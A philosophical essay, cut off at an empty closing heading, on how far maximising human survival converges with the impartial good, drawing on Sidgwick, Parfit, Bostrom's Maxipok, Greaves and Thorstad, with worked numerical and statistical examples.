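# Human survival and the impartial good: how far do the two aims converge?

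## What are the two aims, and what would count as convergence?

Writing about the long-term future often pairs two aims. The first is to make human survival as likely as possible. The second is to promote the impartial good, which is how good outcomes are when every being's interests count equally, whatever its species and wherever and whenever it lives. Many arguments for reducing extinction risk treat survival as the best means to the impartial good, on the assumption that most of the good the future could hold would be lost if humans disappeared. How far that is true depends a good deal on what the two aims mean.

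The two aims seem to favor the same option in many choices. Suppose a government can pay for a network of laboratories that detects new pathogens early, and would otherwise waste the money. The network lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. It also spares people a lot of illness and protects whatever good may come later. Hardly anyone with either aim would object to funding it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical choice in which the two aims seem to conflict. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth, and the risk that one of them does so this century is 1%. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future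 time. Anyone who cares only about survival should want the government, but refusing it is better for the impartial good. If a future without the government is worth 100, refusing gives a 99% chance of 100, for an expected value of 99, while accepting gives a certain 95.

Whether the aims conflict depends on the size of the risk. If the terrorists had a 6% chance of success, refusing would be worth only 94 on average, and both aims would favour the government. So two people can disagree about whether the aims conflict in a given case without disagreeing about either aim.

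### Whose survival?

"Our own survival" can mean at least three things: the survival of the people now alive, of humanity, or of Earth-originating intelligent life, which includes any intelligent successor to humanity, biological or artificial.

Each of the two wider meanings has a corresponding kind of extinction. Human extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens* and all its descendants, including successor species and uploads (human minds running on computers). Total extinction is the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life, including any civilisation that AI systems might build. Total extinction entails human extinction, but human extinction can happen without total extinction. For example, AI systems could kill every human and then run their own civilisation for billions of years, or humanity could die out and another animal could evolve the intelligence to build cities much later.

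The survival of people now alive is distinct from both. If people freely decided to have no children, all those alive today could live to a great age, but humanity would still die out in little more than a century. Ordinarily, humanity continues after everyone now alive has died.

These differences affect what counts as working for survival. A researcher who tries to stop AI systems from seizing control is working for the survival of humanity and of the people now alive. If the AI systems would have built a lasting civilisation, though, she has changed who controls the future, and perhaps how good it is, but has done nothing to prevent total extinction.

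Writers do not always distinguish the meanings. In *Existential risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens "Earth-originating intelligent life", then in the next sentence described it as one that imperils "humankind as a whole". Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, warns that even "human extinction" can refer to a wide range of scenarios.

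In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts from the extinction of the human species and finds that this is not quite what an impartial person should fear. Humanity must end at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the worry has to be about *premature* extinction. Our descendants might evolve into a new species without anything bad having happened, or they might leave an uninhabitable Earth and live well elsewhere. Greaves ends up with the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The word "sentient" is needed because a civilisation of machines that feel nothing would count as intelligent life on many definitions, yet might contain nobody for whom anything goes well or badly. Her revisions make the definition depend less on being human as the reason for caring about survival becomes more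 impartial.

### The impartial good

The usual source for the idea of an impartial good is the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he held that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. If a medicine would help one patient greatly and another slightly, impartiality allows us to give it to the first.

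Sidgwick applied the principle to animals as well as humans, because he thought it would be arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He also counted future people, since "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". We may give less weight to effects on later generations because we are less sure of them, but not merely because they are later. Sidgwick took the good to be happiness, but someone can accept his impartiality and hold that knowledge or friendship is also good in itself. He did not accept bare survival as a final end, because he could not see why the physical processes of life should be worth prolonging apart from the consciousness that goes with them.

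Because the future is uncertain, people who pursue the impartial good usually compare actions by expected value. They list the possible outcomes of an action, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results, as in the world government case. To do this, they need a way to value outcomes, and in particular to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total. Fifteen billion people with a wellbeing of 8 each (120 billion in all) are better than ten billion with a wellbeing of 10 each (100 billion). Sidgwick likewise concluded that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls. He assumed that human life contains more pleasure than pain on average, though he knew that some thoughtful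 people denied this. If they are right, the total view gives no reason to want more such lives.

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better *for someone*. Making existing people happy is therefore an improvement, but creating additional happy people is not in itself, because nobody would have been worse off if they had never existed.

The two views differ over extinction. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process by which people die or stop reproducing, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Torres discusses, compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. On the total view, the second is far worse if future lives would be good, because it kills the last 1% and also prevents all later lives. Torres holds that all the badness of extinction lies in Going Extinct. On that view,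 the second catastrophe is worse only by the extra suffering and deaths.

Voluntary childlessness shows the same split. Jan Narveson, who defends a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, sees nothing bad in it even if humanity ends as a result. Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Both are trying to be impartial. Greaves is more guarded than Narveson, and thinks the implications of person-affecting views for extinction are less clear than those of the total view. She also points to views that give strong priority to reducing suffering, on which premature extinction may not be bad at all.

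Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends two versions of this view. As Thornley explains in *Summary*, a digest of the paper, one is about the value of our actions and the other is about what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill treat reducing extinction risk and steering between different lasting futures as separate ways to affect the far future, so longtermism does not by itself put survival first.

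Bostrom defines the last term, existential risk, as a risk that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers many outcomes other than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of an AI system that takes over, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans around much as we keep giant pandas. Humanity would survive, but this would still be an existential catastrophe. A global totalitarian regime that never falls would be another.

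This makes "existential risk" a misleading term when the topic is survival. Greaves proposes defining an existential catastrophe as, roughly, any event about as bad as premature extinction or worse. On a definition like that, the claim that preventing existential catastrophes serves the impartial good is close to a truism, because an event must be very bad to count as one. The claim that preventing extinction serves the impartial good, by contrast, needs an argument that the futures in which we survive are worth having. Many defences of survival are really defences of the broader aim.

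### Three strengths of convergence

The two aims converge when the same actions serve both, however different the aims themselves are. Sidgwick argued that the standard for judging conduct need not be what people consciously aim at, and that if general happiness grows faster when people act from other motives, the utilitarian should prefer those motives. He suggested that each of us should, for the sake of universal good, attend mainly to a limited number of people, mostly those close to us. The claim that we should look after our own species' survival for the sake of the universe has the same form, with humanity in the place of family and friends.

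The two aims can agree about actions weakly or strongly. They agree on *direction* if what helps one usually helps the other, on *ranking* if they put all the available actions in the same order, and on the *best option* if the same action is best for both.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the century if we do nothing, and the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not. (The zero is a simplification that ignores animals, aliens and any AI successors.) Doing nothing then has an expected value of 90. Each of five actions changes the chance of survival, the value of the future if humanity survives, or both.

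| Action | Change in chance of survival (percentage points) | Change in value if humanity survives | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent world government | +4 | −2% | +2.1 |
| Treaty to slow the most dangerous technologies | +3 | +2% | +4.9 |
| Early-warning network for pathogens | +2 | none | +2.0 |
| Stocked underground shelters | +0.5 | none | +0.5 |
| Arms race in engineered pathogens | −3 | −1% | −3.9 |

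The second column gives each action's score for the survival of humanity, and the last column gives its score for the impartial good. The two scores always agree in direction, since every action that raises the chance of survival also raises expected value, and the arms race lowers both. The correlation between the columns is about 0.9, and nine of the ten pairs of actions are in the same order in both. The exception is the top pair, where the world government is best for survival but the treaty is best for the impartial good.

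Someone who picks the world government because it is best for survival gets only 2.1 of the 4.9 available points of expected value, or about 44%. Someone who picks the treaty gives up a quarter of the possible gain in survival. So a person could correctly notice from this table that survival and the impartial good nearly always go together, and still lose more than half of the achievable good by using survival as a guide. Five invented actions cannot show how often we should expect the top options to differ in this way, which is a statistical question.

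Convergence shouldn't require the same action to come top every time. If the best action for survival captured 99% of the achievable good, hardly anyone would care about the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* allows for such small gaps in its version of Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that those pursuing the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In this version, when the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. The essay's illustrative thresholds are 90% of the maximum possible impact for "near-best" and 88% for "close to near-best". The same test can be applied to bare survival. The treaty in the table fails it because the treaty is the best action overall but achieves only 75% of the possible gain in survival.

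Near-perfect convergence between the survival aim and the impartial good means that they agree on the best option, or something close to it, across most important choices. This is a much stronger claim than it may sound. In a single choice, the two aims can agree on the best option and disagree about how to rank the rest. But if they agree on the best option in every set of options, including every pair, they must rank all the options identically. Someone who claims near-perfect convergence is therefore committed to the two rankings being mostly the same. Testing the claim also requires specifying what "our" means and how to value outcomes, because the survival of people now alive might fit a person-affecting view quite well and the total view badly. A single exception, such as the world government case, would not refute the claim, but a large class of important choices with the same structure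 would.

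## Why is it surprising when one action is best for two aims?

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about how people can do the most good, introduced this problem with an invented conversation. Oliver has concluded that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she mainly wants to improve human welfare, and Oliver answers that donating to the opera is best for that too. Opera may well do something for human welfare, but Oliver picked it for its effect on the arts. It would be odd if none of the alternatives, which include malaria nets and vaccines, did more for welfare.

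To see why this is surprising, imagine scoring every option on both aims and plotting one score against the other. If the aims are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud, which Lewis calls no convergence. If the points lie on a rising straight line, which he calls strong convergence, the same option is certain to be best for both aims. Most pairs of aims fall between these two cases, and the points form a tilted ellipse, which he calls weak convergence. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but the world's fastest sprinter is not the best javelin thrower.

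In *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers*, Scott Alexander compares altruism, the aim of making a society happier, with vitalism, the aim of making it stronger. Curing disease, creating wealth and advancing technology all serve both. The aims conflict when someone pursues either without limit, which might mean putting everyone on a heroin drip for altruism or bulldozing cathedrals to build tank factories for vitalism. Alexander thinks we should mostly concentrate on the ordinary cases, where altruists and vitalists are natural allies. That seems right as advice about whom to work with, but it is less help to someone who has one grant to give and must choose among the top options.

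### Why the best options separate

One reason is that the options that are best for one aim can involve trade-offs with the other. Fitness helps with both running and throwing, but an elite athlete has to decide which to train for, and getting slightly better at one can mean getting much worse at the other. The world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* involves a trade-off like this.

The best options for two aims can also differ by chance, without any trade-off between the aims. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, supposes that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 will be three above. About eleven of the 500 should also be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, which brings their total across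 both traits to five or more. Only one or two of the ten most intelligent people should reach that total, because most of them are fairly ordinary in conscientiousness. So the richest person probably comes from the larger group, even though intelligence always helps.

The correlation can also be much weaker among the options people seriously consider than among all options. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* pointed out that if you cut off the top right corner of a scatter plot with a diagonal line, the points in that corner can show a negative correlation even when the whole plot shows a positive one. For example, schools that admit students on their total test score can end up with students whose maths and verbal scores are negatively correlated.

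Something similar happens with the five invented actions in the earlier table, where the correlation between survival and the impartial good was about 0.9. Much of that correlation comes from the arms race in engineered pathogens, which is terrible for both aims. Nobody with either aim would propose it, and without it the correlation falls to about 0.58. The fact that disasters are bad for both aims is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that both aims favor funding the same good project.

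### How large is the gap?

With some simplifying assumptions, we can calculate how well the best option for one aim should do on the other. Suppose the scores on each aim follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is r. Then an option's score on the second aim is

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z

where X is its score on the first aim and Z is everything else that matters to the second aim, also standard normal and independent of X. Choosing the option with the highest X tells us nothing about its Z, which is 0 on average. The winner's expected score on the second aim is therefore r times its expected score on the first.

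The expected highest score among n options grows slowly with n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* estimates it as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is about 3.24 for 1,000 options. If r = 0.9, the best option for the first aim has an expected score of 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 on the second. We'd expect only about two of the 1,000 options to score higher. If r = 0.5, its expected score is 1.62, and about 53 options should score higher.

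On average, the best option for one aim therefore achieves a share r of the best possible score on the other, however many options there are, if an average option counts as achieving nothing. With r = 0.9, the share is 90%, just above the 88% threshold that *Beyond Existential Risk* used for "close to near-best". But individual cases vary a good deal. If the best option for the first aim scores exactly 3.24 on that aim, there's about a one in six chance that it scores below 2.48 on the second, or about 77% of the expected maximum.

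The chance that one option is best for both aims, by contrast, depends heavily on the number of options. With two options and a correlation of r, it is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 67% for r = 0.5 and 86% for r = 0.9. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the writer Gwern Branwen used simulations to find the correlation needed for a 50% chance that the same option is best for both. That correlation is about 0.78 with 10 options and 0.91 with 100. A correlation of 0.9 gives a 50% chance with about 70 options, so with 1,000 options, different ones will be best for the two aims more often than not.

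As the number of options grows, the chance of a shared winner falls towards zero for any correlation below 1. This follows from a result that the statistician Masaaki Sibuya published in 1960, which *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) summarises: the extremes of two normal variables become independent in the limit unless the variables are perfectly correlated. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, proved that the chance of a shared winner tends to zero exactly when the limiting extremes are independent. (They had weather in mind, and wanted to know how often one storm causes the record rainfall at two stations.)

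A more extreme option needs more luck to be equally extreme on the second aim. If an option scores t on the first aim, we expect it to score rt on the second, so it needs luck to make up the gap of (1 − r)t and reach t there as well. Measured in standard deviations of the variation in second-aim scores that the first score doesn't predict, this gap is t × √((1 − r)/(1 + r)), which grows without limit as t rises. The table gives the chance of making up the gap at two levels.

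| Correlation | Expected score on the second aim of the best of 1,000 options for the first | Chance that an option at the one-in-a-thousand mark on the first aim reaches it on the second | Same chance at the one-in-a-million mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 24% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 3.21 | 41% | 37% |

When two aims are highly correlated, the chance that one option is best for both falls slowly as the number of options, n, grows. A formula by Ledford and Tawn, which *Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (2018) reproduces, implies that the chance shrinks roughly in proportion to n raised to the power −(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation, with a logarithmic term that lowers it somewhat further. This is slower than Branwen suggests in describing the chance as approaching 1/n, its value for unrelated aims. Going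 from a thousand options to a million would cut the chance to a thousandth of its former level for unrelated aims, and to a tenth or a little less for r = 0.5. For r = 0.9, it would fall by only about a third to a half.

A theorem in *Dynamic Bivariate Normal Copula* (2015) implies that, as the number of options n grows, a shared winner stays likely only if the gap between the correlation r and 1 shrinks about as fast as 1/ln n. Extrapolation from Branwen's figures suggests that an even chance of a shared winner among a million options would require a correlation of about 0.97.

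The first aim can still be a good guide to the second. Branwen notes that even when two variables have a correlation of 0.9999, the best option on one will sooner or later not be the best on the other, so we shouldn't conclude from such a mismatch that one is irrelevant to the other. He also thinks it's strange to care so much about whether an option comes first, when what usually matters is how high it scores.

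### Do heavy tails make a shared winner likelier?

Lewis lists three things that make it less surprising for one option to be best for two aims. The first is having few options. If Oliver and Eleanor could only donate to the opera or punch people in the face, donating would be better for almost any aim. The second is a high correlation between how well options serve each aim. We wouldn't be surprised if the best runner over 100 metres were also the best over 200 metres. We would be surprised if she also threw the discus furthest. Both fit the calculations above.

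His third condition is that the scores have heavy tails, meaning that a few options score far above the rest. Lewis, who credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggests that the ellipse would then stretch out to a sharp point. This matters because the best charities or policies may well be many times better than typical ones.

As stated, the condition is doubtful. Suppose scores on both aims are normally distributed, and we replace each score y with eʸ, which makes the distributions heavy-tailed. A few points on the plot now lie far out to the top and right, but the highest-scoring option on each aim is unchanged. Dombry and colleagues make the general point that increasing transformations of the scores don't change the chance that one option is best on both aims. That chance depends only on how the two rankings are related.

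A shared winner can be more likely when extreme scores on the two aims occur together. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) contrasts the normal case, which doesn't allow for this in the limit, with several other models, including one based on Student's t-distribution. One way to produce joint extremes is to multiply two correlated normal scores by the same random number, which is occasionally very large and then makes both scores extreme. With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom (a fairly heavy tail), the chance of a shared winner stays above about one in eight, however many options there are.

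Heavy tails also help if they belong to something the two aims share. Suppose the score on the second aim is the score on the first plus some unrelated noise. If the first score is heavy-tailed and the noise isn't, the top option is often so far ahead that the noise can't change the winner. This may be the case Cotton-Barratt had in mind. If an asteroid were going to hit the Earth next month, deflecting it would be best for both aims on most views, and the side effects of the various deflection plans would hardly matter. But if the noise has equally heavy tails, it will decide the winner on the second aim about half the time. So the condition should be that a few actions are exceptional in a way that counts for both aims, and none are comparably exceptional in a way that counts for only one.

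Heavy tails can also increase the value lost when the two aims favor different options. Suppose the true value of an option is eʸ, where y is its normal score. Then an option that scores 3.24 is worth about 1.4 times as much as one that scores 2.92, and about five times as much as one that scores 1.62. With r = 0.5, someone who chose by the wrong aim would typically lose four fifths of the achievable value.

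### When is survival a good proxy?

If we know only how well some options serve one aim, the best option for that aim is also our best guess for the other. If Eleanor knew only how each donation would affect the arts, she should choose the opera. Her guess would probably be wrong, because there are so many alternatives, but no other guess would be more likely to be right.

Usually we know more than this, and Lewis asks why we shouldn't look directly for what we want. A coach picking a relay team should time the runners rather than measure how far they can throw. A proxy is better only when what we want is so hard to estimate that our estimates of the proxy correlate more strongly with the true outcome than our direct estimates do.

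As an invented example, suppose survival has a correlation of 0.9 with the impartial good, and our estimates of how actions affect survival have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, those estimates have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with the impartial good. Choosing the action that looks best for survival out of 1,000 then gives an expected score of 0.54 × 3.24 = 1.75 on the impartial good. If our direct estimates of the impartial good have a correlation of only 0.3 with the truth, using them gives 0.97, so survival is a much better guide. If the direct estimates were as accurate as the survival estimates, they would give 1.94 and be the better guide. Even in the first case, it would be best to combine both kinds of estimate, which gives about 1.88 if their errors are independent.

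Someone can reasonably use survival as a proxy for the impartial good without believing that the best action for survival is also the best action overall. The case for doing so depends on our ignorance, and it gets weaker as we learn more about what makes futures in which humanity survives good or bad. Survival would also have to be a better proxy than the alternatives, such as how well institutions correct their mistakes, and we'd need some reason to think that it correlates highly with the impartial good. That correlation may fall if people start designing actions to promote survival, because some of those actions will do so by sacrificing everything else.

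Climate policy illustrates the use and limits of a proxy. Burning less fossil fuel reduces carbon emissions and air pollution, which kills many people, so policies that reduce one often reduce the other. But the best options for each differ. Taking the sulphur out of diesel fuel is among the most effective ways to reduce deaths from air pollution, but it does little for the climate. By a rough estimate, replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution by a factor of about 15 but only halves carbon emissions. Someone who judged energy projects only by their carbon emissions would miss most of the benefit of switching to gas and would never choose the diesel policy.

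We can measure air pollution quite well, so there is little reason to use carbon as a proxy for it. But nobody can measure how an action today affects the far future, so it is fair to give an option with good evidence behind it on one aim more credit on related aims, by the same reasoning as in the example with 1,000 actions. This supports treating such an option as probably good, but claiming that it is *best* requires a correlation much nearer to 1.

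The climate case also suggests that looking for the best option on either measure may be a mistake. If we care equally about deaths from heat and from smoke, we should choose the policy that prevents the most deaths in total, even though it might not be the best at preventing either kind. The impartial good is a total of this kind, and survival is one of the things that contribute to it.

### What should we expect of survival?

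Survival and the impartial good are much more closely related than opera and human welfare, because on many views most future good depends on survival. This explains why actions that serve one aim tend to serve the other, but not why the same action would be best for both, since actions can also affect how good the future is if we survive.

A simple model gives a rough idea of when one action would be best for both aims. Suppose an action's score for the impartial good is the sum of two independent parts: the value it adds by changing our chance of survival, and the value it adds by changing how well things go if we survive. If actions differ equally in both parts, the correlation between survival and the impartial good is about 0.71. If they differ twice as much in the survival part, the correlation is about 0.89, and the best action for survival would on average achieve almost 90% of the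 highest possible score for the impartial good. With a million options, a correlation of 0.97 gives an even chance that the same action is best for both aims. To reach that correlation, actions would have to differ four times as much in the survival part as in the other.

The two parts may not be independent. A treaty that prevents a war might help with both, which would raise the correlation, while the world government raises one and lowers the other. The million options are also not a million independent draws, because many are slight variations on the same project. Both points make it hard to quantify how surprising convergence would be. Under the model, though, defenders of convergence have to argue that surviving futures differ little in value, or that we have little influence over which of them we get compared with our influence over survival.

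How surprising the overlap is also depends on how broadly we describe the options. "Reduce extinction risk" is a large category of actions, and if the only alternative is "reduce poverty", it wouldn't be very surprising for the same category to come first on both aims. It would be more surprising for the same project within that category to come first on both, because some ways of preventing a pandemic leave behind better institutions and others leave behind permanent surveillance. We should therefore expect someone pursuing the impartial good to choose somewhat different projects from someone pursuing survival alone. If the two lists of recommended projects are identical, either one kind of effect outweighs the other or nobody has assessed the other separately, perhaps because whoever made the lists already wanted survival to be the answer.

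## Why have impartial thinkers put survival first?

Most impartial arguments for putting survival first start from how long the future could be. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between that war and extinction was "very much greater".

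In a world of eight billion people, a war that kills everyone causes only 80 million more deaths than a war that kills 99%, so it is worse almost entirely because of the later lives it prevents. The Earth should remain habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a day, less than a second of it would have passed. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and their descendants could live through much of the rest, but a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so.

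This argument relies on Sidgwick's claim that future people count as much as we do. It also requires that the survivors recover, that humanity lasts for much of the available time, and that the later lives are good on the whole. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit believed this last claim only tentatively. Parfit gave another version that relies less on the number of lives. In this version, achievements in science, art and progress towards a just world matter most, and extinction would prevent the greatest of these, which probably lie in later centuries.

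Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The psychology of existential risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They dropped the word "peace" from his comparison because people's positive associations with it could have skewed the answers (Schubert 2018, *Psychology of existential risk*). Participants thought that we should prevent extinction, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. More of them did when told that the future would be extraordinarily good. So some of the disagreement with Parfit is probably about how good the future will be, rather than how much future people matter.

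### Astronomical waste

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it contains about 10¹³ stars and each could support ten billion people, which makes 10²³ people at a time. He roughly estimated that about a hundred trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling those stars. The estimate is much higher if people can exist as computer simulations. If advanced technology could get 10⁴² operations per second from each star, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once.

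Given these numbers, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should take priority over speed. Suppose the settled period would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, which is as much as we would gain in expectation by raising the chance that it happens at all by one percentage point. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. We could realistically speed up settlement by only years or decades, so he thought that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

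The number of lives per second makes no difference to Bostrom's comparison, because it multiplies both sides. It does matter when we compare either side with benefits confined to the present. It also multiplies the value of lasting changes in the future's quality, which Bostrom's comparison leaves out. Making the whole settled period 1% better would be worth about as much as reducing the risk by one percentage point, however many people lived in that period. So the size of the future can explain why an impartial person would put survival ahead of speed, or ahead of relieving poverty now, but not why she would put it ahead of making the future better.

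### What does Maxipok claim?

Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom also gave an estimate that doesn't assume space settlement or simulated minds. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

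Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to "maximise the probability of an 'OK outcome'". He defined an OK outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". Since existential catastrophes include more than extinction, even a perfect argument for Maxipok would not justify aiming only at survival.

He meant the rule for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, a restriction that *Beyond Existential Risk* includes in the rule itself before disputing it. He called it at best a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion, and said it isn't absolutely valid because there are moral ends other than preventing catastrophe. He thought it was useful for setting priorities, since altruism is too scarce to use on whatever feels good. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never rule out extinction completely,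 so following maximin would mean assuming that it is coming and enjoying ourselves.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects to calling such a rule "false", since nobody expects a heuristic to be right every time. We should ask how often following it leads to good choices, compared with other rules the same people might adopt. This is fair to Bostrom, but it also weakens the support he can offer for near-perfect convergence.

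### A common cause

Bostrom's argument in "Astronomical Waste" is addressed to utilitarians, but many other people have reasons to oppose extinction. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, bases such reasons on five things, according to *Ethics of existential risk*: the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. For example, someone who cares about the past may think we should preserve what earlier generations left us.

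technicalities (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, gives a more general argument. Suppose someone thinks that only art makes life worth living. Extinction would destroy all the art there is and prevent any more, so this person has a reason to reduce existential risk. The same goes for knowledge, friendship, justice or nearly anything else that people value for its own sake.

Not everyone puts human survival first. It may not matter to egoists, or to people who think that duties to those close to them outweigh duties to any number of strangers. Some people think that we should honour a value in our own conduct rather than promote it in the world. On this view, an honest person needn't try to make honesty last for as many centuries as possible. Others think that life is bad on the whole, or care more about avoiding futures full of suffering than about avoiding extinction.

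A commenter on the post noticed that the argument also works in reverse. Extinction would end all cruelty, injustice and pain, so anyone who thinks these are bad has a reason to welcome it. Most people's values give them reasons on both sides, and the argument doesn't show how to weigh them.

technicalities accepts that "good to reduce" is much weaker than "the most important thing to do". To get from one to the other, the post adds that extinction must be fairly likely fairly soon, and that we must be able to do something about it. But even both conditions together aren't enough, because each person may have a better way to promote what they value.

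Suppose one donor values art, another knowledge and a third friendship. Each thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that a future with humanity in it is worth 100 by their own standard. A pathogen-detection project would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 0.1 to each of them. But the first donor could instead endow schools that make all future culture 0.2% richer in art, which is worth 0.18 to her and nothing to the other two. If the others have similar options, none of the three would put detection first, even though they all agree that extinction would be terrible.

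But if all three cooperate by funding detection, and the benefits add up, each gains 0.3 instead of 0.18. So preventing extinction can be an excellent joint project for people with different values, even when it's nobody's first choice. This is a good reason for alliances and may explain some of the cause's broad support, but it doesn't show that someone whose only aim is the impartial good should choose the same project. technicalities also remarks that convergence like this is often suspicious when people are persuading themselves or others.

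### How much is surviving this century worth?

The figures of 10¹⁶ lives and upwards depend on the assumption that if we get through the present dangers, we have a good chance of lasting a very long time. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) considers what follows without that assumption. He argues that believing existential risk is very high undermines the belief that reducing it has astronomical value, though many people hold both. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

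He begins with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth v. Every century has the same probability r of extinction, and nothing of value happens afterwards. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose r is 20%. We have an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on, so the future's expected value is 4v. If we halve this century's risk to 10% and leave later risks alone, the chances become 90%, 72%, and so on, and the expected value rises to 4.5v, a gain of half a century's worth of value. If r is 2% instead, halving this century's risk raises the expected value from 49v to 49.5v, which is the same gain.

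Cutting this century's risk, r, by a fraction f raises our chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, whatever r is. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more of it, but the expected future is shorter in the same proportion.

On this model, eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. That would still be a great achievement, but small reductions in risk no longer automatically outweigh everything else. With r at 20% and a billion lives in each century, reducing risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 50 lives, compared with a hundred million on Bostrom's figures.

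Much of the gap comes from an ambiguity in "reducing existential risk." Bostrom's calculation requires raising the chance that humanity survives the whole billion years, but a project that makes this century safer leaves all the later dangers in place. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists confusing the two as one of the errors that inflate such estimates. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting a billion years, extinction risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century.

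Several changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk, but most don't help people who think the risk is high. If we measure reductions in percentage points, going from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be hard for anything we do today to achieve, and it is worth only about 0.56v if the risk starts at 20%.

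Growth in the value of later centuries does more to strengthen the case for reducing risk. If the value of a century rises with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v when r is 20% and 49,950v when r is 0.2%. Steady expansion in all directions through space might make value grow with the cube, which gives 60.5v when r is 20%. At the same risk, exponential growth above 25% per century would make the expected value infinite. But Thorstad finds it implausible that such growth could continue forever, and it's hard to see how it could in a finite region of space.

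We might also doubt that the risk is so high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If we are unsure which rate is right, the lower one has more effect on the expected benefit of reducing the risk. Removing a one-percentage-point chance of extinction now saves 1% of humanity's expected remaining time, which is about 10 years at Stern's rate and 100 at a tenth of it. If we find the two rates equally credible, the average saving is 55 years, whereas averaging the rates first would give only 18.

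The reply also points out that only extinction cuts the future off as the model assumes. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might last a very long time before an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them. So if much of someone's 20% is the risk of collapse rather than extinction, the simple model underestimates how long humanity would last. But the survivors' future might be worth much less than ours could be.

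### The time of perils

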